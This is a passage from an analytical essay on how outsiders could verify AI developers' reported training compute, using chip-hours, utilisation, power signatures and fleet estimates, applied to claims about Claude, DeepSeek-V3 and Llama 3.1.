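A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or, on Nvidia's newest chips, 4 bits. Shorter formats are less precise but often faster. According to the manufacturers' figures that Enskat and Wiesner collected, Nvidia's L4 peaks at 30 trillion operations per second in its 32-bit mode and 121 trillion in 16-bit, while AMD's MI210 peaks at 181 trillion in both. A verifier therefore can't apply one conversion factor to every chip.

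A utilisation figure can also be interpreted only alongside the peak speed used to calculate it. An H100 at 40% of its 8-bit peak performs as many operations as one at about 80% of its 16-bit peak, so a verifier who uses the wrong peak will be wrong by a factor of two. Some training runs mix number formats, so the correct peak can be an average that a verifier can calculate only from the developer's records.

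### Recomputation

During training, a chip processes a piece of text and then works backwards through the same steps to find how to adjust each parameter. The backward stage needs intermediate results from the forward stage. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again when needed, which is called recomputation.

Repeating operations during training creates two totals for the same run: the operations the model needs, each counted once, and all the operations the chips perform. Under the six-operations rule, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two of them in the forward stage. Repeating the whole forward stage therefore raises the total from six to eight, or by a third. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. That increase is larger than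 one full repeat of the forward stage would produce, so their example is probably near the high end.

Recomputation can add much less computing if developers repeat only the steps whose results take up the most memory. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, this approach added about 5% to the computing for a model with 22 billion parameters and about 1% for one with a trillion. An outsider who does not know which method a developer used could be wrong by anywhere from 1% to a third or more, and the top of that range exceeds the 30% tolerance in the European guidelines.

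Counters built into the chips can measure the work they perform. Pedersen and colleagues combine two of them:

measured utilisation = share of cycles in which the matrix units are busy × clock speed / maximum clock speed

A chip's matrix units do nearly all the arithmetic in AI work, so its utilisation can be estimated from how often those units are busy and how fast the clock runs. If they are busy for half of the cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the estimate is 40%. This method needs no access to the developer's code. In controlled tests, its estimates were within two percentage points of the true figure, after a correction for the padding that chips add to make matrices fit. Across 608 real training jobs, the estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the utilisation that the training software reported.

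Software errors caused some of the disagreement. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54.27%, which made the job look like one of the most efficient at the company, but the counters measured 25.58%. The software's formula mishandled an unusual part of the model's design and greatly overstated the number of operations. Pedersen and colleagues attribute such errors to formulas that do not fit new model designs. A developer's own figure can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if its staff are honest and have all the records.

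A cloud company could read the same counters for its customers' jobs, but a verifier would also need to know the number format and trust the machine that supplied the readings.

### Three ways to convert

Baker and colleagues describe three tests that compare a developer's declared work with the work its chips could have done. In each test, the verifier first confirms the declared operations, for example by re-running a sample. An honest developer can fail any of them.

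The simplest method assumes that the developer ran its jobs efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier assumes a high utilisation. If the assumed figure were too low, the verifier would attribute more chip-hours to the declared work than it had needed, and the developer could use the excess for something else. But a high figure can make an inefficient developer appear to be hiding computing. Suppose a developer's software is slow, and a run takes 30 million H100-hours at 20% utilisation to perform 2.2 × 10^25 operations. If the verifier assumes 50%, the declared work accounts for only 12 million of those chip-hours. The other 18 million look like undeclared computing, enough for 3.2 × 10^25 operations at the assumed rate.

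This could happen often, given the average on Nvidia's own clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that developers have achieved on similar work, and offering technical help to those who fall short. Such help could reveal valuable engineering methods to a competitor, so it might require compensation.

Another method estimates the operations that the chips performed from measurements such as their power draw. The verifier multiplies power by the operations a chip performs per unit of energy, adds up the results over time, and compares the total with:

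operations explained = declared operations × (operations performed / operations needed)

The ratio in brackets allows for recomputation. The strictest verifier would set it to 1, which allows for none. A developer that honestly declared 10^25 operations but performed 1.5 × 10^25 with recomputation would then have 5 × 10^24 left to explain. The verifier could instead allow a higher ratio and require developers to stay below it. Banning recomputation would make the calculation simpler but training less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so this method suits inference better than training.

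Estimating operations from energy is difficult because chips use a lot of power even when they do little arithmetic. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, processing 128 texts at a time instead of one increased utilisation 36 to 72 times, depending on the chip, but increased power only 1.1 to 2.0 times. On the A100, power rose from 189 to 307 watts, and the same amount of energy produced roughly 40 times as many operations. A verifier who knew only the energy used could not tell whether a chip was doing a lot of arithmetic or mostly moving data.

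Power tracks utilisation much more closely once the kind of work is known. Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from utilisation with an average error of around 10% when they used one formula for each type of chip. With a separate formula for each chip, number format and batch size (the number of texts processed together), the error fell to around 1%. A verifier has to estimate utilisation from power, which magnifies the error. Each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts on the A100, so a 10% error at 300 watts corresponds to almost 7 percentage points, or a quarter of the estimate when utilisation is 28%. A 1% error in power would change the estimate by only about 2%.

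A small experiment in 2026 tried this conversion on two V100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2017. The researcher ran 88 configurations of a language-model training job, ten times each, while recording power, memory activity and the traffic between the two chips. Software calculated the true number of operations from the matrix sizes. The researcher then fitted a formula to two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1% using all three measurements and 12.9% using power alone. A small neural network reduced it to 10.4%. The strongest attempt to mislead the estimator raised the median error to about 25%.

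The 10.4% error was measured on two old chips, whereas a modern cluster has tens of thousands of newer ones. The test jobs trained on random tokens, all used the same number format, and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. Even if the error stayed at 10.4% at full scale, it would be large in absolute terms. At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical developer with an average of 45,000 H100s would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in a quarter. A 10.4% error would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the European threshold.

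The remaining method does not estimate operations at all. The verifier looks for a physical pattern that fits the declared work:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected physical signature

The signature might be the way power rises and falls, or the way data flows between machines. Large training runs have a fairly distinctive power pattern because the chips calculate together at high power, exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm with a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data.

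With this setting, the method wrongly flagged inference as training in 1% of the five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms every day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence over many periods before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test gave three false alarms.

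These results come from simulated data. The model of training power uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. They warn that some legitimate work has a similar rhythm, such as using a group of chips only to read users' prompts, or running a model through a large batch of test questions overnight. In their measurements on a single A100, the chip's power management also produced a regular pulse. An honest operator could trigger the alarm in any of these ways and would then have to show what the chips had been doing.

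Scher and Thiergart propose reducing such errors by giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would record an approved job's power pattern while checking what the job does, and afterwards would only need to watch for changes in the pattern. A major software update would require another visit.

A signature can show that a large training run is under way and for how long, but the verifier still needs the utilisation to convert that time into operations. The method is best suited to confirming which chip-hours belong to training, and one of the other two methods would be needed to determine how much training took place.

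### The share that goes to final training runs

Even if a verifier knew exactly how many operations a developer had performed in a year, most of them would probably be experiments and inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared final training runs with all research and development (R&D) computing at three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
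|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. OpenAI's figure is less certain because Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents for investors. These gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's share of research computing costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If the period was four years, R&D computing would come to $7 billion and the share would fall to about 7%. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and outsiders do not know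 how OpenAI separates "training" from "research".

To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu mostly started from each model's training compute:

cost = operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Epoch assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of training operations, so it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million and the highest $1.2 billion, or 2.6% to 24% of OpenAI's R&D computing. Multiplying the geometric means of the ranges for chips, time and price gives about $390 million, which is most of the $480 million that Epoch's share implies for all of OpenAI's final runs.

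MiniMax's result also depends on the video generator Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost but could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family of models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to the shares at the other two companies. That figure is a little too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the R&D total.

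These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a higher share of operations. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation, since researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. If final runs took 10% of the chip-hours at 40% utilisation and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would still account for only 18% of the operations.

An outsider can't use these shares to confirm a company's reported training compute, because Denain and Wu calculated most of them from reported or estimated training compute. The shares do show how little a company-wide total reveals about one run. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so its final runs took about 7% of its total computing spending. If those runs had actually been twice as large, the total would have been only 7% higher, and an outside ledger with a 10% error would not reveal the difference.

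The earlier worked example assumed a large final run, which took 30 million of the 97.2 million available chip-hours, or 31%. At OpenAI's 7%, the run would have taken 6.8 million, which is less than the residual of 8.2 million and about the same as the residual's standard error of 6.1 million. The developer could then have trained a second model of the same size without any clear sign in the balance. If it declared only its final run, the residual would be 93% of its capacity, nearly all of it ordinary experiments and inference. The verifier would learn almost nothing from that residual until the developer declared its other uses and somebody checked them.

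The shares may also have changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on R&D computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025. Both changes would lower the final run's share. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

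### Work that is hard to classify

Even a complete list of jobs would not settle how much training a developer did, because some work belongs in more than one category.

Synthetic data is the clearest case, because the European rules count the inference that produces private training data as part of training. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 operations generating text and trains three models on all of it. Each model's total correctly includes the full 10^25, but a verifier who adds up the three totals counts the generation three times and overstates the developer's computing by 2 × 10^25 operations. The balance could then show a negative residual even though every declaration was correct. Census takers have the same problem when divorced parents each list the same child.

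*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a record of the computing to the data itself. A secure processor beside each chip would record how many operations had gone into every intermediate result and pass the result on with a signed receipt. A verifier could then add up the receipts, back to the random numbers from which training began, to get the total for one set of parameters. Each receipt would need to identify the operations it covered so that the verifier could avoid counting them twice. This would solve much of the attribution problem, but it requires a new component next to every AI chip.

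Reinforcement learning is harder to divide because the same job does both training and inference. The model attempts a task many times, which is inference. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts for every one it learns from, all of equal length. Each attempt takes 2 operations per parameter per token, so eight take 16, and learning from one takes 6. Inference therefore makes up 73% of the operations. If inference runs at 10% utilisation and learning at 30%, inference takes 89% of the chip-hours.

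A verifier would record this job as mostly inference if they classified it by what the chips were doing, but as entirely training if they classified it by purpose. The power pattern would not resolve this, because most of the chips would probably look as if they were serving customers. Chips that adjust the parameters may also spend time waiting for chips that generate text, because the speed of this stage depends on how quickly finished attempts arrive, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

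Utilisation is also most uncertain for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. A million H100-hours would yield 3.6 × 10^22 operations at 1% utilisation and twenty times as many at 20%. This uncertainty mattered little when pretraining used about 100 times as much computing as all later stages, as Epoch AI says it did for most language models until recently. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning quickly, so the stage that is hardest to measure accounts for a growing share of training compute.

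The total also depends on whether it includes abandoned work. Suppose a developer plans to train a model for 100 days on 10,000 H100s. On day 60 its engineers find a fault and return to a checkpoint from day 40. The run now takes 120 days and 28.8 million chip-hours, but 4.8 million of those produced parameters that nobody kept. At 40% utilisation, that is 6.9 × 10^24 operations. Receipts traced back from the finished model would leave them out, while a cloud company's bill would include them. Both totals are correct, but the second is 20% larger.

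A developer may also abandon a run. In Denain and Wu's figures, a large model that is never released counts as other research, because only released models have final runs. The category therefore depends on a decision the developer makes after the computing is over. Unlike a recorded birth, a training run can be reclassified as an "experiment" once its results disappoint, and reclassified as training if the developer later uses its parameters to start another model. To prevent this, a verifier could ask developers to register every large run when it begins and keep it in the account under the same name, whatever happens to the model.

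## The check applied to published claims

Developers have published enough figures for an outsider to try the ledger on their reports. Anthropic has given an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the chip-hours for one model, stage by stage, and Meta published both chip-hours and operations for another. How much an outsider can learn about each report from the ledger depends mainly on how large the run was relative to the developer's whole fleet.

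### The smallest run an outside ledger could detect

Anthropic's claim uses the same number as California's threshold, 10^26 operations, so a run of that size is a good place to start. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the run takes:

10^26 / (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

That is about 8,000 chips running for a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. The run would use 0.67% of the roughly 10.4 billion chip-hours that a fleet of that size supplies in a year. Half the width of the interval is about 437,000 chips, enough for 55 such runs in a year, so Anthropic could have done dozens more or dozens fewer of these runs than an outsider supposed without contradicting the fleet estimate.

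Anthropic had far fewer chips for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the fleet at 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 564,000 over 2025, which gives 4.9 billion chip-hours. The run would take 1.4% of those. Dividing Anthropic's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion by the same chip-hours gives $1.38 each. Prices for long contracts in August 2025 ran from about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, so the bill and the fleet estimate roughly agree. But the price range is wide enough that about 15 runs of 10^26 operations could still go undetected.

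The test that nuclear inspectors use has a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss is at least about 3.3 standard errors. To detect one run of 10^26 operations with that probability in a year's account of the end-2025 fleet, a verifier would need a standard error of about 0.2% of the chip-hours. If the account covered only the 90 days of the run, the run would take up 2.7% of the fleet, and a standard error of 0.8% would be enough. The AI Futures Project hopes to keep the error of its strongest audit within 6%, which over a year equals nearly nine such runs.

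### Number formats and newer fleets

These figures treat each H100-equivalent as an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI's unit is based on 8-bit speed. If Anthropic trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation, the run would take 35 million chip-hours, or 0.34% of a year's capacity, and half the interval would cover about 109 runs.

Most AI chips have been about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the same conversion worked for nearly all of them. But in the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov puts the ratio for Nvidia's Rubin generation at 4.4. A group of Rubin chips rated at one million H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed would do the 16-bit work of only about 455,000 H100s. An analyst who missed this would overstate the group's capacity for 16-bit training by a factor of 2.2.

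Anthropic's fleet has also grown a lot since 2025. Epoch AI has no formal estimate for 2026, but it lists two large additions in the first half of the year: about 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, and about 200,000 at Amazon's campus in Indiana. Adding these to the end-2025 estimate gives nearly 1.7 million, not counting Anthropic's other new contracts.

The company's computing bill also suggests that its number of chips grew. The bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Forlini, and $9.9 billion in the third. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* adds that it rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. Half of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity at higher prices, so the number of chips must have grown by less than the 77% that spending did. Dividing the third-quarter bill by the rental prices assumed earlier gives an average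 fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for the quarter, with a range from 1.2 to 2.4 million.

Epoch AI reported in May that some forecasters expected Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch's model of the 2025 fleet has about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, Anthropic would have 4.3 to 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true number could be higher.

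| Fleet | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of a year's capacity for one run of 10^26 | Half the range, in runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 0.67% | 55 |
| Third quarter of 2026, from the computing bill and assumed prices | 1.7 (1.2–2.4) | 0.47% | 75 |
| End of 2026, from power forecasts | 4.8 (4.3–5.2) | 0.17% | about 55 |

The range in the last row reflects only the spread of the power forecasts. It leaves out the uncertainty in converting power to chips, so the real range is wider.

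### McCandlish's statement about Claude

McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute it takes to train Claude.

It is unclear how many models "most" refers to. The programmer Simon Willison's weblog lists 16 names for Anthropic's 2026 releases, nine in the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families and seven in Mythos and Fable. Nesov thinks the statement is compatible with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 operations. If all of those did, only eight of the 16 would be under the limit, which is not a majority. But Anthropic released Fable and Mythos versions with the same number together on three occasions. If each pair counts as one model, eight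 of the 13 models are under the limit and the statement is true. A verifier would have to decide how to count the models before measuring any computing.

Suppose the nine smaller models took 10^26 operations each and the other seven took 3 × 10^26. Training all 16 separately would then take 3 × 10^27 operations, or about 240,000 chips for a year. If the statement is false and every model took 3 × 10^26, the total rises to 4.8 × 10^27, or about 385,000 chips for a year. The difference is about 144,000 chips, a sixth of the width of Epoch's interval for the end-2025 fleet. It would be smaller if some of the models shared training. Nesov suspects, for example, that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, in which case adding their totals would count the shared part twice.

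The ledger could refute the statement only if the models had been very large. If Anthropic had a fleet at the top of Epoch's range and spent a year training only the nine smaller models, they would have had to average 2.4 × 10^27 operations each, 24 times the limit McCandlish gave, to use up the fleet's capacity.

Anthropic's spending on computing could also easily have covered larger runs. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third spent on serving customers. The rest, at least about $6 billion, is enough for more than 40 runs of 10^26 operations at about $140 million each.

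The fleet estimate therefore cannot confirm or refute McCandlish's statement. A note by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, is slightly more informative. Willison (2025) quotes the note, which reports that Anthropic told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it would buy 10 to 25 million chip-hours at $2 each, or about 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit at 40% utilisation. This is consistent with a total below 10^26 operations, but Anthropic supplied both the cost and the limit. The cost is also weaker evidence if Anthropic trained the model in 8-bit, because $50 million would then buy 10^26 operations at about $1.42 per chip-hour.

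Outsiders can also work backwards from the price of a model. Nesov starts with what Anthropic charges for each token and its likely profit margin, estimates how many parameters the model can use per token at that cost, and then assumes a ratio of training tokens to parameters. For the Opus 4 models, Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

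After McCandlish's statement, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. This revised estimate is below the limit, but it isn't independent support for the statement because Nesov chose the inputs to fit it. The revision does show how uncertain such estimates are, since plausible changes to the assumptions reduced the result by a factor of four.

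There is little reason to think Anthropic would report a false figure to avoid regulation. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A developer trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for a threshold that covered more of its own models.

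A commercial motive for reporting low training figures is easier to find. Willison transcribed a video for Anthropic's stock-market listing in which the company told investors about "compute multipliers", methods that let it train an equally capable model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that would have needed 100 units of computing needs 25. Low training figures support the claim that Anthropic has such methods. The company also presented the multipliers as an advantage that competitors would find hard to copy.

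### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and many readers were surprised by how little computing it had taken. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the total:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
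|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The simplest check is whether the numbers agree with each other. DeepSeek gives 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens of pretraining, so 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2,664,000 chip-hours. On 2,048 chips this is 54 days, which matches the report's "less than two months". Someone inventing figures could easily make them agree, so the check mainly rules out typing errors.

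Comparing the chip-hours with the model's size is a better test. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the usual formula, pretraining took:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

At full 16-bit speed, 2,664,000 H800-hours would supply 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so utilisation was about 35%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak is about 17%. The run mixed both formats, so the appropriate peak is between the two. Utilisation from 17% to 35% is ordinary for a large run, so the reported chip-hours are plausible.

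An analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 operations. That is three times what the chips could have done even at their full 8-bit speed, so the report would look fraudulent.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and confirm the number of parameters. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm, because it can't be determined from the parameters.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's fleet add almost nothing to the test. A figure of around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation circulated in early 2025. A fleet of that size would supply 438 million chip-hours a year, enough for 157 runs like V3. The fleet's size would cast doubt on the report only if DeepSeek had fewer than about 2,000 suitable chips, and its critics suspected that it had many more.

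Much of the public argument was about cost, which the balance does not test. The $5.576 million is the cost of renting 2,788,000 chip-hours at an assumed price, and DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments. At the three companies Epoch AI studied, final training runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of spending on research computing. If DeepSeek was similar, its research computing for the period would have cost $25 million to $58 million at the same price. Buying the 2,048 chips at $25,000 to $32,000 each would have cost $51 million to $66 million, without the servers and network. These figures measure different costs, so none of them contradicts the $5.576 million.

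Other critics doubted that DeepSeek had obtained all of its chips legally. The balance cannot settle this either, because an H800 and a smuggled H100 have the same peak speed, and replacing one with the other changes neither side of the calculation. An investigator would need serial numbers or import records.

During post-training, DeepSeek trained V3 on outputs from one of its R1 models, which work through problems at length. The table also has no separate entry for training that R1 model or producing its outputs. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into the published R1 at about $294,000, on 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total.

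More recent evidence about DeepSeek's hardware comes from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes DeepSeek running inference for V3 and R1 users on clusters of H800s. Each chip generated an average of 1,850 tokens per second, so producing a trillion tokens would take about 150,000 chip-hours. Training on a trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, only a fifth more, although training requires three times as many operations. A verifier who knew how much text DeepSeek had produced could use such rates to estimate the inference entry in the company's account.

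When reading users' prompts, each H800 handled up to 9,213 tokens per second, but more than half of these came from a cache of earlier results and needed little new arithmetic. The chip processed only about 4,026 new tokens per second, so an analyst who used the higher number would overstate the operations by a factor of 2.3.

The paper's purpose was to prepare DeepSeek's models for a system of Huawei chips. If those chips take over some of the inference, a ledger for DeepSeek will have to include them. Outside counts of Huawei's chips are much less certain than counts of Nvidia's. The paper does not cover the hardware DeepSeek uses for training.

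### An open model with more published figures

Meta published unusually complete figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024 for anyone to download. The training took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which compares it with DeepSeek-V3. Meta also reported 15.6 trillion training tokens and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so the formula is straightforward:

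6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This matches Meta's total, probably because Meta used the same formula. The chip-hours provide a separate check. Running at full 16-bit speed for those hours, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so overall utilisation was about 35%. Meta reported 38% to 43% while training was in progress. Restarts and other interruptions could account for the difference.

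The comparison between the two models also supports DeepSeek's reported chip-hours. Llama took 11.6 times as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining and about 11.5 times as many operations. V3 uses about a tenth as many parameters for each token, so DeepSeek could finish in so few chip-hours without exceptionally fast chips or software. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but someone who accepts the number of training tokens has little reason to doubt the chip-hours.

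However, two developers could both understate their training, and a false report can pass these checks if the developer falsifies the right figures together. Suppose Meta had reported half as many tokens and half as many chip-hours. The operations would also have halved, utilisation would still have been 35%, and every formula would have balanced. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't misstate the model's size, but it can still reduce the other figures in proportion.

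A power figure helps check reported chip-hours only if it comes from a separate record. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s, which would have taken at least 80 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the data centre, the run would have drawn about 22 megawatts and used 43 gigawatt-hours. If Meta calculated its energy use from its reported chip-hours in this way, the two figures would agree even if the chip-hours were wrong. An electricity company's meter would record 80 days of high consumption, and if Meta reported half the chip-hours, they would account for only 40 of those days.

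Outside estimates of Meta's whole fleet are too rough to detect the same false claim. Epoch's median estimate of the chips available to Meta's AI laboratory at the end of 2024 is 248,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 124,000 to 480,000. The Llama run used 1.4% of the compute the median fleet could supply in a year, and half the interval's width is equivalent to about 50 such runs.

### Reports the ledger would reject

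The ledger works much better for finding reports that are far too high. The table gives the largest training run that each of the five developers could have completed in 100 days with its fleet at the end of 2025. The middle column uses Epoch's median estimate for each fleet and assumes that the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The last column uses the top of Epoch's interval for each fleet and assumes that every chip ran at its full 8-bit speed, which no real run achieves.

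| Developer | Largest plausible run | Extreme limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.0 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^28 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.4 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^28 |
| Anthropic | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^28 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 3.4 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^28 |
| SpaceXAI | 2.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

Even the middle column is a generous estimate, because to reach it a developer would have to stop serving customers and connect chips at many different sites. Anthropic's largest known site at the time, the Amazon campus in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents and could have completed about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days on its own.

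David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 operations for leading models passes this check. A run of that size would need about 293,000 H100s for 100 days, a quarter of Epoch's median estimate of Anthropic's fleet. A report of 10^28 from Anthropic would be hard to believe, and one of 10^29 would be impossible unless Epoch had missed most of the company's chips.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026), which describes an automated system for evaluating AI-written research reports, discusses a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" H800-hours to train. The correct figure is 2.788 million, a thousand times smaller, but a human annotator had marked the statement as correct. Checking it against the ledger would have exposed the error, because DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need 155 years to supply 2,788 million hours. To finish in 57 days, DeepSeek would have needed about two million H800s, which is more AI computing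 power than Epoch's central estimate for all of China a year later, including smuggled chips.

The automated checker flagged the error in the units, but it also incorrectly flagged the $5.6 million cost as an outside estimate, when DeepSeek had published the figure in its own report.

The final table gives the result for each claim. The residuals are in chip-hours, after subtracting only the claimed run.

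| Claim | Independent record | Residual | Uncertainty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most 2026 Claude models took no more than 10^26 operations | Anthropic's estimated fleet, over one year | 10.35 billion after one such run | ±3.8 billion, or 55 runs | Neither confirmed nor refuted |
| DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours | Rumoured fleet of 50,000 chips, over one year | 435 million | Unknown, but only a fleet below about 2,000 chips would contradict the claim | Plausible, not confirmed |
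| DeepSeek-V3 took 2,788 million H800-hours | The same fleet, over 57 days | −2.7 billion | The fleet would have to be 41 times larger | Rejected |
| Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours | Estimated fleet of Meta's AI laboratory, over one year | 2.1 billion | ±1.6 billion, or 50 runs | Plausible, not confirmed |
| A leading model took 10^27 operations | Anthropic's estimated fleet, over 100 days | 2.2 billion | ±1.1 billion | Possible |
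| Hypothetical: Anthropic completed a run of 10^29 operations in 100 days | The same fleet, at full 8-bit speed | −11 billion | ±1.1 billion | Rejected |

DeepSeek's cost has no row because the ledger has no independent price to compare it with. The rows for V3 and Llama are marked "plausible" because of the comparison between chip-hours and operations. The fleet estimates alone would have been consistent with almost any smaller number and many larger ones.
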